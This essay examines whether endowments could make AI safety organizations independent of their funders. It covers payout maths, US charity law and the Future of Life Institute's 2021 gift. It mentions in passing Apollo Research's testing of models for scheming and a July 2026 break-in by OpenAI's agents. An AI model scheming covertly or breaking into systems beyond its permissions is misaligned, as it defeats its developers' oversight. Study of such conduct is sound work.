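# Endowments and irrevocable gifts as a basis for independent AI safety organizations

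## What an endowment is and what it costs

An endowment is a fund that a charity invests and keeps, spending only a small part each year. Universities, museums and some think tanks have endowments. Organizations that study the risks of AI mostly rely on grants instead, and even a large grant typically lasts only two or three years.

An AI safety organization might find that a safety technique its main funder has backed for years does not work. If it publishes the finding, the funder can decline to renew its grant without making threats or breaking an agreement, and the researchers know this when they decide what to publish. Renewal pressure is the influence this option gives the funder. It can affect researchers even if the funder would never punish a finding, which makes it hard to observe from outside.

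Funders sometimes withdraw support quickly. On October 3, 2026, three days after announcing its main grants for the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew one of them over statements by the recipient that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The donors behind the fund would not pay the remainder, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. The dispute was about public statements rather than a research result, so the case is related but not a direct example. An organization with enough capital could have continued without the grant. The amount needed can largely be calculated, and charity law governs how a board may use it.

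### Who pays for AI safety work in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates AI safety funding. It mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund lists expected 2026 giving for thirteen funders, totaling about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. The total is rough because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The next largest funders are the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million (an estimate, as the foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November), the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy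 at $200 million, and two European funders, Macroscopic and Astralis, at about $100 million each.

AI companies and governments contribute less in grants. According to Manifund, the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing resources worth $250 million over five years for British research, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of over £27 million, to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have contributed alongside charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million. Governments also run their own safety institutes, but Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks these have had trouble keeping staff. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) also quotes him as saying that groups like Redwood Research, which helped investigate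 a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, would not exist without philanthropy. Berger is not a neutral source, since Coefficient funds Redwood, but the sums support his claim: $36 million in November 2025, then a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, publishes its donations by date, so outsiders can see when funders renew their support. Its *Funders* page lists nine payments from Coefficient between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling $47.8 million, or about 96 percent of the value of donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch also earns money from contracts, some with AI companies. Other groups have a broader mix of funders. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder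 Support* (2026).

Donors who want to endow safety organizations may soon have more money to do so. Anthropic has listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### Endowments in law and in audited accounts

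People use the word "endowment" loosely. To a donor, it means a fund whose income the charity spends and whose principal it preserves. *The Law of Endowments* (Dryburgh, 2017) defines it legally as a fund that the charity may not wholly spend on a current basis under the terms of the gift. Whether a fund meets the legal definition depends on what the donor wrote, not on the fund's size.

A true endowment is a fund whose donor requires the charity to keep it for the long term and spend only a prudent part each year. A quasi-endowment is unrestricted money that a board chooses to treat the same way, though the board may later decide to spend it all. A term endowment is a true endowment with an end date. The commissioners who drafted an earlier uniform law gave the example, reprinted by the Wisconsin Legislature, of a gift whose income the charity may use for ten years and whose principal it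 may spend after that.

An endowment is a kind of restricted gift, which is a gift that the donor has legally limited to a particular purpose or period. A three-year grant for one research project is also a restricted gift, but not an endowment.

American charities' audited accounts sort net assets into two columns, those with donor restrictions and those without. An organization might receive four gifts of $10 million each. The first is unrestricted and stays in the bank. The second is also unrestricted, but the board votes to treat it as an endowment. The third donor sets a ten-year term, and the fourth wants the fund to last forever. The accounts will show $20 million in each column until the ten years are up, when the third gift moves to the unrestricted column. Readers have to go to the notes to find the board's fund, known as a quasi-endowment. *Navigating the New Endowment Landscape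 Under UPMIFA and FAS 117-1*, a guide from the law firm Robinson Bradshaw, explains that accounting rules call for disclosure of such board-designated funds as well as donor-restricted ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and funds work on the risks of advanced AI, received one of the largest single gifts in the field in 2021. At the end of 2025 it had $4.3 million of net assets. Its *Financial Statements* show no restricted assets, so on paper it has no endowment.

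### How much capital a budget needs

The payout rate is the share of a fund's value that the charity spends in a year. The endowment needed to fund a budget is the budget divided by that rate, so an organization that spends $10 million a year needs $250 million at a payout rate of 4 percent and $200 million at 5 percent. Charities typically spend between 3 and 5 percent of the fund's average value over a past period, according to *Higher Education Endowments*, a guide from the law firm Taft.

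They cannot go much higher for long, because the fund has to grow with prices. Call the yearly return *r*, fees *f* and inflation *i*. If the charity spends a share *p* of the fund at the end of each year, the fund keeps its purchasing power when

*p = r − f − i*

A return of 7 percent, minus fees of 0.5 percent and inflation of 2.5 percent, leaves a sustainable payout of 4 percent. On a $250 million endowment, the fees come to $1.25 million a year, an eighth of the $10 million annual budget. If fees double to 1 percent, the sustainable payout drops to 3.5 percent and the same budget requires $286 million. Under the original assumptions, different payout rates have the following results.

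| Payout rate | Capital for a $10 million budget | Purchasing power of the fund after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $333 million | 121% of the start |
| 4% | $250 million | 100% |
| 5% | $200 million | 82% |
| 7% | $143 million | 55% |

The calculations above use general inflation, but an AI safety group's costs may rise at a different rate because its purchases are unusual. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. If a group's costs rise by 5 percent a year and investment returns stay the same, the sustainable payout falls to 1.5 percent, and a $10 million budget requires a $667 million endowment.

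Growth is an even harder problem. In 2022 Epoch received $1.96 million in general support from Coefficient. At a 4 percent payout, a $49 million endowment would have provided that amount every year, adjusted for inflation, indefinitely. But Epoch's latest renewal is $68 million over three years, or nearly $23 million a year, and the same endowment would now cover less than a tenth of that. Redwood's new grant works out at $35 million or more a year, and replacing it with a 4 percent payout would take an endowment of at least $875 million. That is most of what the largest funder in the field expected to commit to all recipients in 2026. Unless new donors appear, endowing a few organizations at their present size would therefore mean funding far fewer organizations overall.

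Markets also fall, and a charity can't easily cut its staff by a third one year and rehire them the next. Most endowments therefore use a smoothing rule, which applies the payout rate to an average of past values. Suppose a fund has been worth $250 million for years and pays out 4 percent of the average of its last three year-end values, or $10 million a year. It then loses 30 percent in a market fall and stays at $175 million for the next few years because returns only just cover spending. Without smoothing, the budget would drop to $7 million at once. With smoothing, the first average is (250 + 250 + 175) / 3 = $225 million, so the budget is $9 million, followed by $8 million the next year and $7 million the year after. This gives the organization two years to adjust, but it leaves less capital in the fund, because spending in those years exceeds 4 percent of the fund's current value, starting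 at 5.1 percent.

If the fund had instead recovered to $250 million after one bad year, the rule would have set the budget at $9 million in each of three years. The total loss is $3 million whether the cut falls in one year or is spread over three. But the method depends on the fall being moderate. After a fall of 90 percent, the fund would be worth $25 million, and the board would have to spend $7 million of it in a year under the same rule.

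### Where the capital can sit

US tax law offers several containers for the money, and they differ in who controls it and in what outsiders get to see.

The simplest holder of an endowment is the operating charity itself. Its own board controls the fund, federal law sets no minimum payout, and the public can read its annual return (Form 990). The return shows assets, spending and senior staff pay, but usually not donors' names. However, a large endowment can put the charity's tax status at risk. Many charities avoid being private foundations by showing broad support. Ordinarily, at least a third of their support over five years must come from the public or government, and gifts from any one private donor count as public only up to 2 percent of the total. Investment income raises the total without adding to the public part, so an organization that replaces its many donors with one big endowment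 can fail this test.

It would then become a private foundation, the form that wealthy families generally use for their giving. The trustees, who often include the donor, control the money. Each year the foundation must distribute about 5 percent of the value of its investments, in grants and the costs of making them, or pay a tax on the shortfall. Foundations that run their own programmes can qualify for a different spending test. A private foundation must also disclose more than other charities do, naming its large donors and listing every grant in its tax return. The fund in the example kept its value by spending 4 percent a year, so on the same assumptions an ordinary foundation, which must distribute about 5 percent, would slowly shrink.

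A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money and normally follows the account holder's advice on grants. Federal law sets no minimum payout for the account. The sponsor reports its grants but not which account holder advised each one, so the public learns a donor's name only if someone volunteers it, as Epoch AI does for three of its supporters. The account holder still decides every year whether to give again, so a grantee faces the same pressure to secure renewal as it does with other funders.

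Supporting organizations come closer to what an endowed safety group would want. A supporting organization is a public charity that exists to support one or more other charities, often by holding their assets. Depending on the type, the supported charity appoints most of its board, the same people control both, or the two are more loosely tied. Large donors may not control any type. A supporting organization doesn't have to show broad public support, and only some of the looser kind must pay out a minimum amount, generally the greater of 3.5 percent of assets or 85 percent of income. Its Form 990 names the charities it supports. The Future of Life Institute reports in its accounts that it is a supporting organization under section 509(a)(3) of the tax code. It drew nearly all of its 2025 income from a related nonprofit, the Lightcone Foundation.

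### The rules on prudent spending

State law governs how fast a charity may spend a true endowment. Under a uniform act of 1972, which 47 jurisdictions adopted, a board could spend a fund's growth above its "historic dollar value", roughly what the donors had put in. But if a $10 million gift shrank in a falling market to $9 million, the fund was "underwater" and the board could spend only interest and dividends, even if the long-term outlook was sound. The collapse of internet stocks after 2000 left many endowments underwater, which the law firm Adler & Colvin gives as a reason for the reform that followed.

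The replacement is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA, 2006), now law in virtually every state. It lets a board spend what is prudent, with no fixed threshold, after considering how long the fund should last, the purposes of the charity and the fund, the economy, inflation, expected returns, the charity's other resources and its investment policy. States can add a presumption that spending more than 7 percent of the fund's three-year average value is imprudent. That limit is generous, because on the table's assumptions a fund that spends 7 percent a year loses nearly half its purchasing power in twenty years. In practice, much of the discipline is paperwork. PKF O'Connor Davies' *Are Nonprofit Boards Meeting UPMIFA Requirements for Endowment Funds?* (2026) tells boards to document the factors they weighed and each year's spending decision,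 and warns that board turnover leads to gaps in the record.

The Future of Life Institute is a Pennsylvania nonprofit, and Pennsylvania never adopted UPMIFA. The state's own statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 5548* (2019), lets a board elect a percentage system for assets received under a trust instrument, unless the instrument directs otherwise. The board adopts a written investment policy and each year picks a figure between 2 and 7 percent, which it must find consistent with preserving the real value of the assets over the long term. It applies that figure to the assets' average value over three or more years. The 2 percent minimum, which UPMIFA lacks, prevents a board that has chosen this system from retaining everything. During the pandemic the legislature raised the ceiling to 10 percent, but only for 2020 to 2022, according to the accountants Schneider Downs (2020).

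These spending limits apply only to donor-restricted endowments. Utah Code's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2007), which follows the uniform text, excludes funds that an institution designates as an endowment for itself from the definition of an endowment fund. A donor-restricted endowment binds future boards unless a court agrees to modify its terms. A safety group with $250 million of unrestricted money could follow a 4 percent spending rule for ten years and then vote to spend the whole fund in the eleventh. Its directors would still owe the charity the ordinary duties of care and loyalty, but no percentage limit would apply.

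## Independence from whom, and how permanent capital could secure it

Donors endow organizations partly to make them independent. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, made it an unconditional gift, part of which serves as an endowment. According to the institute's *Finances* page, the gift "helps guarantee the independence necessary to pursue our mission without compromise". But an organization that is independent of its funders can still depend on a company, a government or the good opinion of colleagues, and capital reduces some of these kinds of dependence much more than others.

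### Five kinds of independence

Endowments most directly address an organization's independence from a funder's renewal decision, meaning that nobody outside the organization decides every few years whether its work continues.

A founding donor who gives once has no renewal to withhold, but can still shape the organization's agenda by writing conditions into the gift, joining the board or picking the first directors, who then pick their successors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, another past donor, has sat on its board since the founding. He is now one of five directors, all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy.

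A safety organization may also need independence from the companies it studies, which can be its donors, its customers, its suppliers of models or its researchers' next employers. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence. Refusing this money is enough for a group that mostly campaigns and makes grants, but a group that tests models still needs someone to supply them.

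Governments can apply pressure through grants and contracts. The Future of Life Institute takes no government money. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A large endowment can also expose an organization to pressure, because a government can threaten to tax a fund it never contributed to. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes proposals to raise the tax on some university endowments from 1.4 to 21 percent.

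The last kind of independence is from the opinion of peers. Researchers in a small field review one another's papers, hire one another's students and advise the same funders. An endowment does little to reduce this dependence and might make it worse. Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008) quotes a defence of large endowments by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who valued universities that decide "on the basis of academic values" rather than following markets or electoral politics. In practice, academics apply those values by judging one another's work. If a safety group's finding embarrasses a method that most of the field believes in, colleagues may receive it coldly no matter who funded it.

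### The argument for an endowment

The case for permanent capital rests on three premises:

1. A funder who can decline to renew a grant can influence research without asking for anything.
2. Permanent capital removes the renewal decision.
3. No equal pressure takes its place.

If all three are true, an endowed organization is freer to publish unwelcome findings than it would be if it relied on grants, even if it still faces some pressure.

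### Influence without a demand

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), supports the claim that funders can have influence without asking for it. They argued that outsiders gain power over an organization by controlling something it needs. That power depends on how important the resource is, how freely the outsiders can decide who gets it, and how few other sources there are. A safety group's main funder is strong on all three counts. The money pays the salaries, a private foundation can turn down a renewal for almost any reason, and one funder accounts for more than half of the field's expected giving in 2026.

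The size of the incentive is easy to work out for a simple case. If *B* is the yearly budget, *s* the share that one funder provides and *Δp* the amount by which a report raises the chance of non-renewal, the expected loss from publishing is

*L = B × s × Δp*

Suppose an organization has an annual budget of $10 million, 80 percent of it from one funder, and publishes a report that makes the funder 20 percentage points more likely not to renew. The expected loss is $10 million × 0.8 × 0.2 = $1.6 million. If an endowment covered half the budget and the funder provided 80 percent of the remaining $5 million, the expected loss would fall to $0.8 million. At a 4 percent annual payout, the endowment would need $125 million to cover its half.

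The expected loss of $1.6 million understates the problem for a group that depends on grants. Losing $8 million out of $10 million would probably close it, so managers who care about its survival will fear that loss more than the expected figure suggests. The half-endowed group would lose $4 million and carry on with $6 million.

However, an organization can reduce the loss more cheaply by having several funders. If eight funders gave $1 million each in place of the single large one, and the report offended only one of them, the expected loss would be $200,000 without an endowment. METR and FAR.AI both take this approach, and METR's *Why donate?* page ties its independence to "a wide range of independent donors". This works only if the funders decide independently. If they share advisers, or watch what the largest funder does, one report can put all eight grants at risk, and the expected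 loss returns to $1.6 million.

The 20 points are an assumption. The true figure could be close to zero for some funders, or even negative, since a foundation that values candour might be more willing to renew after an awkward finding. The premise is therefore about what funders can do. How often they change what researchers publish is an empirical question that the formula can't settle.

### What happens to the renewal decision

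The form of the capital determines whether it removes the renewal decision. The table compares four organizations that each spend $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. It uses the earlier assumptions that capital returns 4 percent a year after fees and inflation and that spending occurs at the end of each year.

| Source of income | Capital needed at the start | Who decides whether the money continues |
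|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | None | The funder, every year |
| Ten-year irrevocable grant, paid at the start | $81 million | Nobody outside for ten years, then a funder |
| Unrestricted endowment | $250 million | The board, which may spend the capital |
| Restricted endowment | $250 million | The donor's terms, unless a court changes them |

A ten-year grant costs about a third as much as an endowment and gives nearly complete protection in its early years. If the funder dislikes a report published in the second year, the organization still has eight years to find other money. By the ninth year, the staff will be thinking about renewal, and they may have another decade of income to lose.

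With an unrestricted endowment, outside funders no longer decide what gets funded, but the board still sets the budget. The board is now the only funder, so a researcher whose project the chair dislikes has nowhere else to apply. The board could also spend the capital on rapid expansion and leave the organization looking for grants a few years later.

The restricted endowment protects against both the funder and a spendthrift board, but its terms can create their own pressure. If the donor to the group that finds a safety technique doesn't work restricted the endowment to research on that technique, the staff's salaries depend on continuing the research, so they have a permanent reason to keep defending the technique. An annual funder might at least have changed its mind. A broad purpose such as "research on the safety of advanced AI" avoids most of this problem.

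In every case, a budget that grows as fast as Epoch's soon exceeds what a fixed endowment can cover. The group would then depend on new funders to renew their grants for whatever part of the budget they paid for.

### Hansmann on why universities have endowments

Universities have had endowments long enough for their history to serve as evidence. In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990), the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann examined the possible reasons for keeping so much money unspent and found most of them weak.

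Hansmann most strongly criticized the usual justification, that fairness between generations requires trustees to preserve the fund so that future students benefit as much as present ones. He argued that future students will probably be richer, so saving for them takes from a poorer generation to give to a richer one. Saving might still be justified on grounds of efficiency, since endowments had earned about 4 percent a year after inflation over sixty years, while income per person had grown by around 2 percent. Even then, a university should count the gifts it expects to receive later and ask whether a dollar would yield more in stocks than in research or teaching. The same question applies to a safety group that saves money while it has useful experiments to run.

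Tax exemption doesn't explain endowments either, because Harvard and Yale were building theirs by the mid-nineteenth century, before there was an income tax. Very large, irregular gifts are a reason to hold money for some years, though not forever. Hansmann also considered less high-minded motives. Donors may want to be remembered, staff want secure jobs, and trustees from business can measure a fund more easily than scholarship. Or universities may simply be following custom.

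Hansmann took the idea of a financial buffer more seriously. In 1986 Yale's endowment was 4.4 times its budget, and federal money made up about a quarter of that budget. He calculated that the endowment could have replaced all federal support for twenty years, or for about eight years if Yale used only the unrestricted part. Yet Yale hardly drew on it in the 1970s, when money was tight. Its spending from the endowment, net of new additions, averaged 2.21 percent a year from 1971 to 1980, against 1.28 percent in the previous decade. Hansmann conceded that a falling stock market had made it a bad time to sell, but he also pointed out that the usual spending rules work against the purpose of a buffer, because they pass the fund's losses on to the budget it is supposed to protect.

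He described two ways an endowment could protect intellectual freedom. It could tide a university over when unpopular ideas cost it income, so that no funder could hold it "hostage in the short term", or it could permanently replace income that came with pressure. The early history of Harvard and Yale gives the idea some support. Harvard got 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature between 1700 and 1800, and Connecticut's legislature gave Yale substantial sums. The legislators had views on religious teaching and sometimes cut the money when the universities resisted. Public funding ended in the early nineteenth century, and by the 1840s endowments supplied more than 40 percent of income at both. Politicians had little say in either university for the rest of the century, but Harvard came under the influence of the Boston business elite that had contributed to its endowment.

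Later evidence is less favourable. When federal money became important after the Second World War, universities that feared for their freedom would be expected to build up their endowments to match, but Yale's shrank relative to its budget for three decades. Hansmann also doubted that universities accumulate endowments as a defence against private donors, because donors so like contributing to them. He still counted protecting intellectual freedom among the more compelling reasons to have an endowment, but he wasn't convinced that it was why universities had them. He also didn't think greater autonomy was always good, citing Adam Smith's worry about "irrelevance and sloth".

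His distinction between a buffer and a replacement affects how much a donor needs to give. Replacing the $8 million funder in the earlier example forever would take $200 million at a 4 percent payout. Replacing it for three years, while the organization looks for someone else, would take about $22 million on the same assumptions. That is a ninth of the capital, and it gives the group enough time to survive one serious quarrel with a funder. But the board must be free to spend the money, so it can't be held in a true endowment with a tight payout limit.

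### Access to unreleased models

An endowment can fund evaluations of AI systems, but it doesn't oblige developers to cooperate. Before a system's release, evaluators need the developer's permission to test what it can do, and useful testing may also require internal documents, training records and interviews with staff.

To avoid financial ties, METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, and it turns down donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees within limits, and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also mentioned the free model access that companies provide. METR still uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which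 companies charge for running their models. An endowment could pay for tokens on public models, but it couldn't oblige a company to provide access to an unreleased one.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Under the terms set out in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own non-public material, and any of them could withdraw without the public learning of it until it approved the release of its information.

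METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had shaped the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how hard to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice anyway. Still, METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it says its need for their cooperation affected its judgment calls. Its account is better evidence than any hypothetical about grants that dependence can influence research without anyone making a demand.

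Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges the parties it works for a fair market price. It refuses pay that depends on the result, accepts no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules remove the reward for a particular answer, but a customer who dislikes the answer can still hire someone else next time. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and had raised money from investors. It reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put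 the mission first. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance work.

An endowment could let Apollo Research do its evaluations for free, or turn down a contract with bad terms. But AI companies would still have to invite it in, and the work it now wants to do requires more from them than before. Apollo has called for assessments of whole training runs, in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the reward signals used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A September 2026 post on Apollo's blog argued that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators embedded in the companies with the same access as employees. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when they are appropriate.

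Even after an endowment removes the pressure from funders, some safety organizations would face equal pressure from another source. A group that works on theory, policy or publicly available models doesn't need a company's permission, so an endowment would remove most of the outside pressure on it. An evaluator of unreleased models needs access from a company, which can refuse it much as a funder can refuse to renew a grant. Laws or binding agreements that guarantee access and prevent a company from quietly withdrawing partway through an evaluation would do more for the evaluator's independence than another $100 million.

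## Where the Future of Life Institute's 2021 gift went

The Future of Life Institute campaigns, advises on policy and makes grants. None of this requires access to a company's unreleased models, so if capital can make any AI safety organization independent, it should be able to make this one independent. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute tokens that it valued at $665.8 million. The institute's tax returns and accounts, and the tax returns of two foundations it set up in 2022, show much of what happened to the money.

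The institute was small before the gift. It received $13.5 million from its founding in 2014 to the end of 2020, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects figures from the institute's tax returns. In 2020 it spent $469,000, paid no salaries and finished the year with net assets of $2.4 million. The $665.8 million gift was about 1,400 times its 2020 spending.

The table shows how the money moved through the institute's books, in millions of dollars. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from ProPublica, and those for later years come from the institute's accounts. "Lightcone" refers to the Lightcone Foundation, one of the two new foundations, which is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

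| Year | Contributions | Of which from Lightcone | Investment income, gains and losses | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | – | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | – | −119.8 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | – | −146.5 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 0.1 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

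### What the tokens were worth

Buterin made his gift in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency. A charity records such a gift as income at its market value when it arrives. The institute reported $670.5 million of contributions for 2021, all but about $4.7 million of it from Buterin. It also reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If the tokens account for the whole loss, the institute sold them for about $542 million, or 81 percent of their recorded value. The price of such a token can drop within days, and selling this many can push it down further.

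This is why sources differ on the gift's size. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* gives its value when it arrived, $665.8 million, and in March 2024 Politico reported about $660 million. Buterin has put it at "something like $500M", a reasonable rough figure for the sale proceeds. The third figure, $537 million, is the institute's net assets at the end of 2021. It includes earlier savings and the year's other gifts, minus $16.1 million of spending, and is close to the sale proceeds only because these items nearly cancel out.

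The institute never had $665.8 million to invest, although a copy of its Wikipedia summary box on Longterm Wiki lists that amount as its 2021 endowment.

### Losses and grants in 2022

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute gave away most of what it had. It granted $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. It spent $6.3 million on everything else and received $21,898 in contributions.

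The investment loss was 28 percent of the institute's assets at the start of the year, about the size of loss a smoothing rule is meant to handle. According to ProPublica's figures, the institute lost $90 million on assets it sold. The remaining $61 million was probably mostly a fall in the value of investments it gave away, because by December it had only $11.4 million of investments left. Almost none of its remaining assets were digital. Over 2021 and 2022, falling prices cost it $274 million, which was 41 percent of the tokens' recorded value and more than the institute and its two new foundations together held at the end of 2022.

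Half of the grant money went to those foundations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page on a fundraising data site, lists grants of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. It dates both grants to 2025, but the amounts match what the foundations reported receiving in 2022.

The other half is harder to trace. Kindora also lists $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsors donor-advised funds. Lightcone reported a grant of the same size to the same recipient in 2022, so this may be a single payment that Kindora credited to the wrong organization. Kindora's summary names no recipient for at least $175 million of the 2022 grants, which is more than Lightcone received. If part of that sum went into other funds that the institute's directors advise, the institute has more capital behind it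 than Lightcone's balance suggests. If all of it went to outside charities, the institute gave away about a third of its wealth in one year.

### The Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation

According to Lightcone's 2022 tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, the Nevada foundation had a great deal of money and no employees. Its president was Max Tegmark, who is also president of the institute. His wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, was treasurer, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was secretary. Jaan Tallinn was the fourth director. All four also sat on the institute's board, which had only one other member, Viktoriya Krakovna. The institute, not Lightcone, paid the three officers, who reported spending an hour a week on Lightcone and 39 hours on related organizations.

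Of the $162.6 million that Lightcone received, $112.6 million came as publicly traded securities. At the end of 2022 it had assets of $147.7 million, including $129.5 million in traded securities, $11.6 million in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash.

Lightcone's only grant that year was the $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where it opened a donor-advised fund. It reported that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. As is usual with donor-advised funds, outsiders can't trace the money further.

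Lightcone is a Type II supporting organization, meaning the same people control it and the charity it supports. The 2022 return lists that charity as the Future of Life Foundation, not the Future of Life Institute. The foundation aims to develop and support institutions that steer powerful technology away from extreme risks. It received its $25 million in 2022 and spent none of it that year, according to its own return on Siviq.

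The Future of Life Foundation also had the same four directors as Lightcone. It counted all four as independent, while Lightcone counted only one. The tax form's definition of independence generally excludes people paid by a related organization, and the institute paid three of the four, so Lightcone's count looks right.

The institute, the oldest and best known of the three charities, has the same legal form as Lightcone. Its 2024 return, also on Siviq, classifies it as a Type II organization supporting the Future of Life Foundation, which the institute itself created and funded.

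The public-support test is a likely explanation. Supporting organizations are exempt from it, but the charity they support usually has to pass. In 2022 the Future of Life Foundation could count only 2 percent of its support as public, because nearly all of it exceeded the cap on how much counts from one donor. New charities have five years before they must pass, and the foundation's five years end in 2026. If it failed the test and became a private foundation, Lightcone and the institute would need another public charity to support, or a different tax status of their own.

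Lightcone's later grants appear on Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page, again under the wrong years. They total $46 million:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $25.3 million |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10.8 million |
| Improve the News Foundation | $8.0 million |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | $1.9 million |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | $40,000 |

The sum for the institute consists of two payments that match its 2023 and 2024 accounts, so the other grants probably date from those years too. Lightcone's 2022 return lists every recipient except the community foundation as a related organization.

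Lightcone's current balance is harder to determine. Subtracting these grants, and the $45.2 million it gave the institute in 2025, from its balance at the end of 2022 would leave about $57 million, but the real figure could be much higher because this ignores three years of investment returns and any new gifts. Kindora also lists $174.4 million for Lightcone, without a label or date, so this may or may not be a later balance.

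### One donor and 99 percent of revenue

The institute nearly ran through its own reserves in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show that it spent $16.3 million that year, received $4.9 million in contributions, and ended the year with $1.2 million. Of those contributions, $4.25 million came as investments, which Kindora's list traces to Lightcone. In 2024 the institute received another $21.05 million in investments and sold most of them to pay its bills.

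In 2025 the institute's spending rose from $17.4 million to $46.2 million. It granted $26.7 million of this to other charities, up from $7.3 million. It spent the remaining $19.5 million on its own work and running costs, including $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5 million on payroll. Lightcone provided $45.2 million. The institute ended the year with $4.3 million, enough for less than five weeks of spending at the same rate.

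Excluding Lightcone's grants, contributions to the institute fell from $624,714 in 2023 to $86,620 in 2024 and $36,821 in 2025. InfluenceWatch reports that a single person gave $600,000 of the 2023 total. The 2025 total would cover about seven hours of the institute's spending that year. The institute says on its website that it continually seeks to diversify its funding, but according to its 2025 audit, it did no fundraising that year.

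The same audit notes that one donor accounted for 99 percent of the institute's revenue. The Future of Life Institute's finance page says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025, and that Buterin's gift helps guarantee its independence. Both describe the same transfers. The auditors treated the institute as a separate legal entity, so they counted Lightcone as they would any other donor, while the website describes Lightcone's money as the institute's own savings.

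Most charities that got 99 percent of their revenue from one donor would face severe pressure to get that funding renewed. But in 2022 all four of Lightcone's directors also sat on the institute's five-member board, and Aguirre was still on Lightcone's board when the auditors signed off in June 2026. An AI company, government or other foundation angered by a report can't cut off the money. Neither can Buterin, who publicly criticized the institute in 2026. The claim of independence from outsiders is therefore well founded.

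The second foundation gives no extra protection to staff who disagree with the directors, because the directors could end a project's funding at Lightcone just as they could at the institute. It doesn't clearly add to the directors' power over staff either, since roughly the same people control the money and decide how to use it.

With this income, the institute can easily afford its policy of refusing money from technology companies, AI developers and governments. Its finance page lists Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among those it refuses, although Musk paid for its first grant program. An earlier version of the page, covering 2024, ruled out large technology companies and developers of artificial general intelligence but didn't mention governments. The current wording doesn't cover personal gifts from AI companies' shareholders or employees, whereas METR's policy does cover gifts from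 employees.

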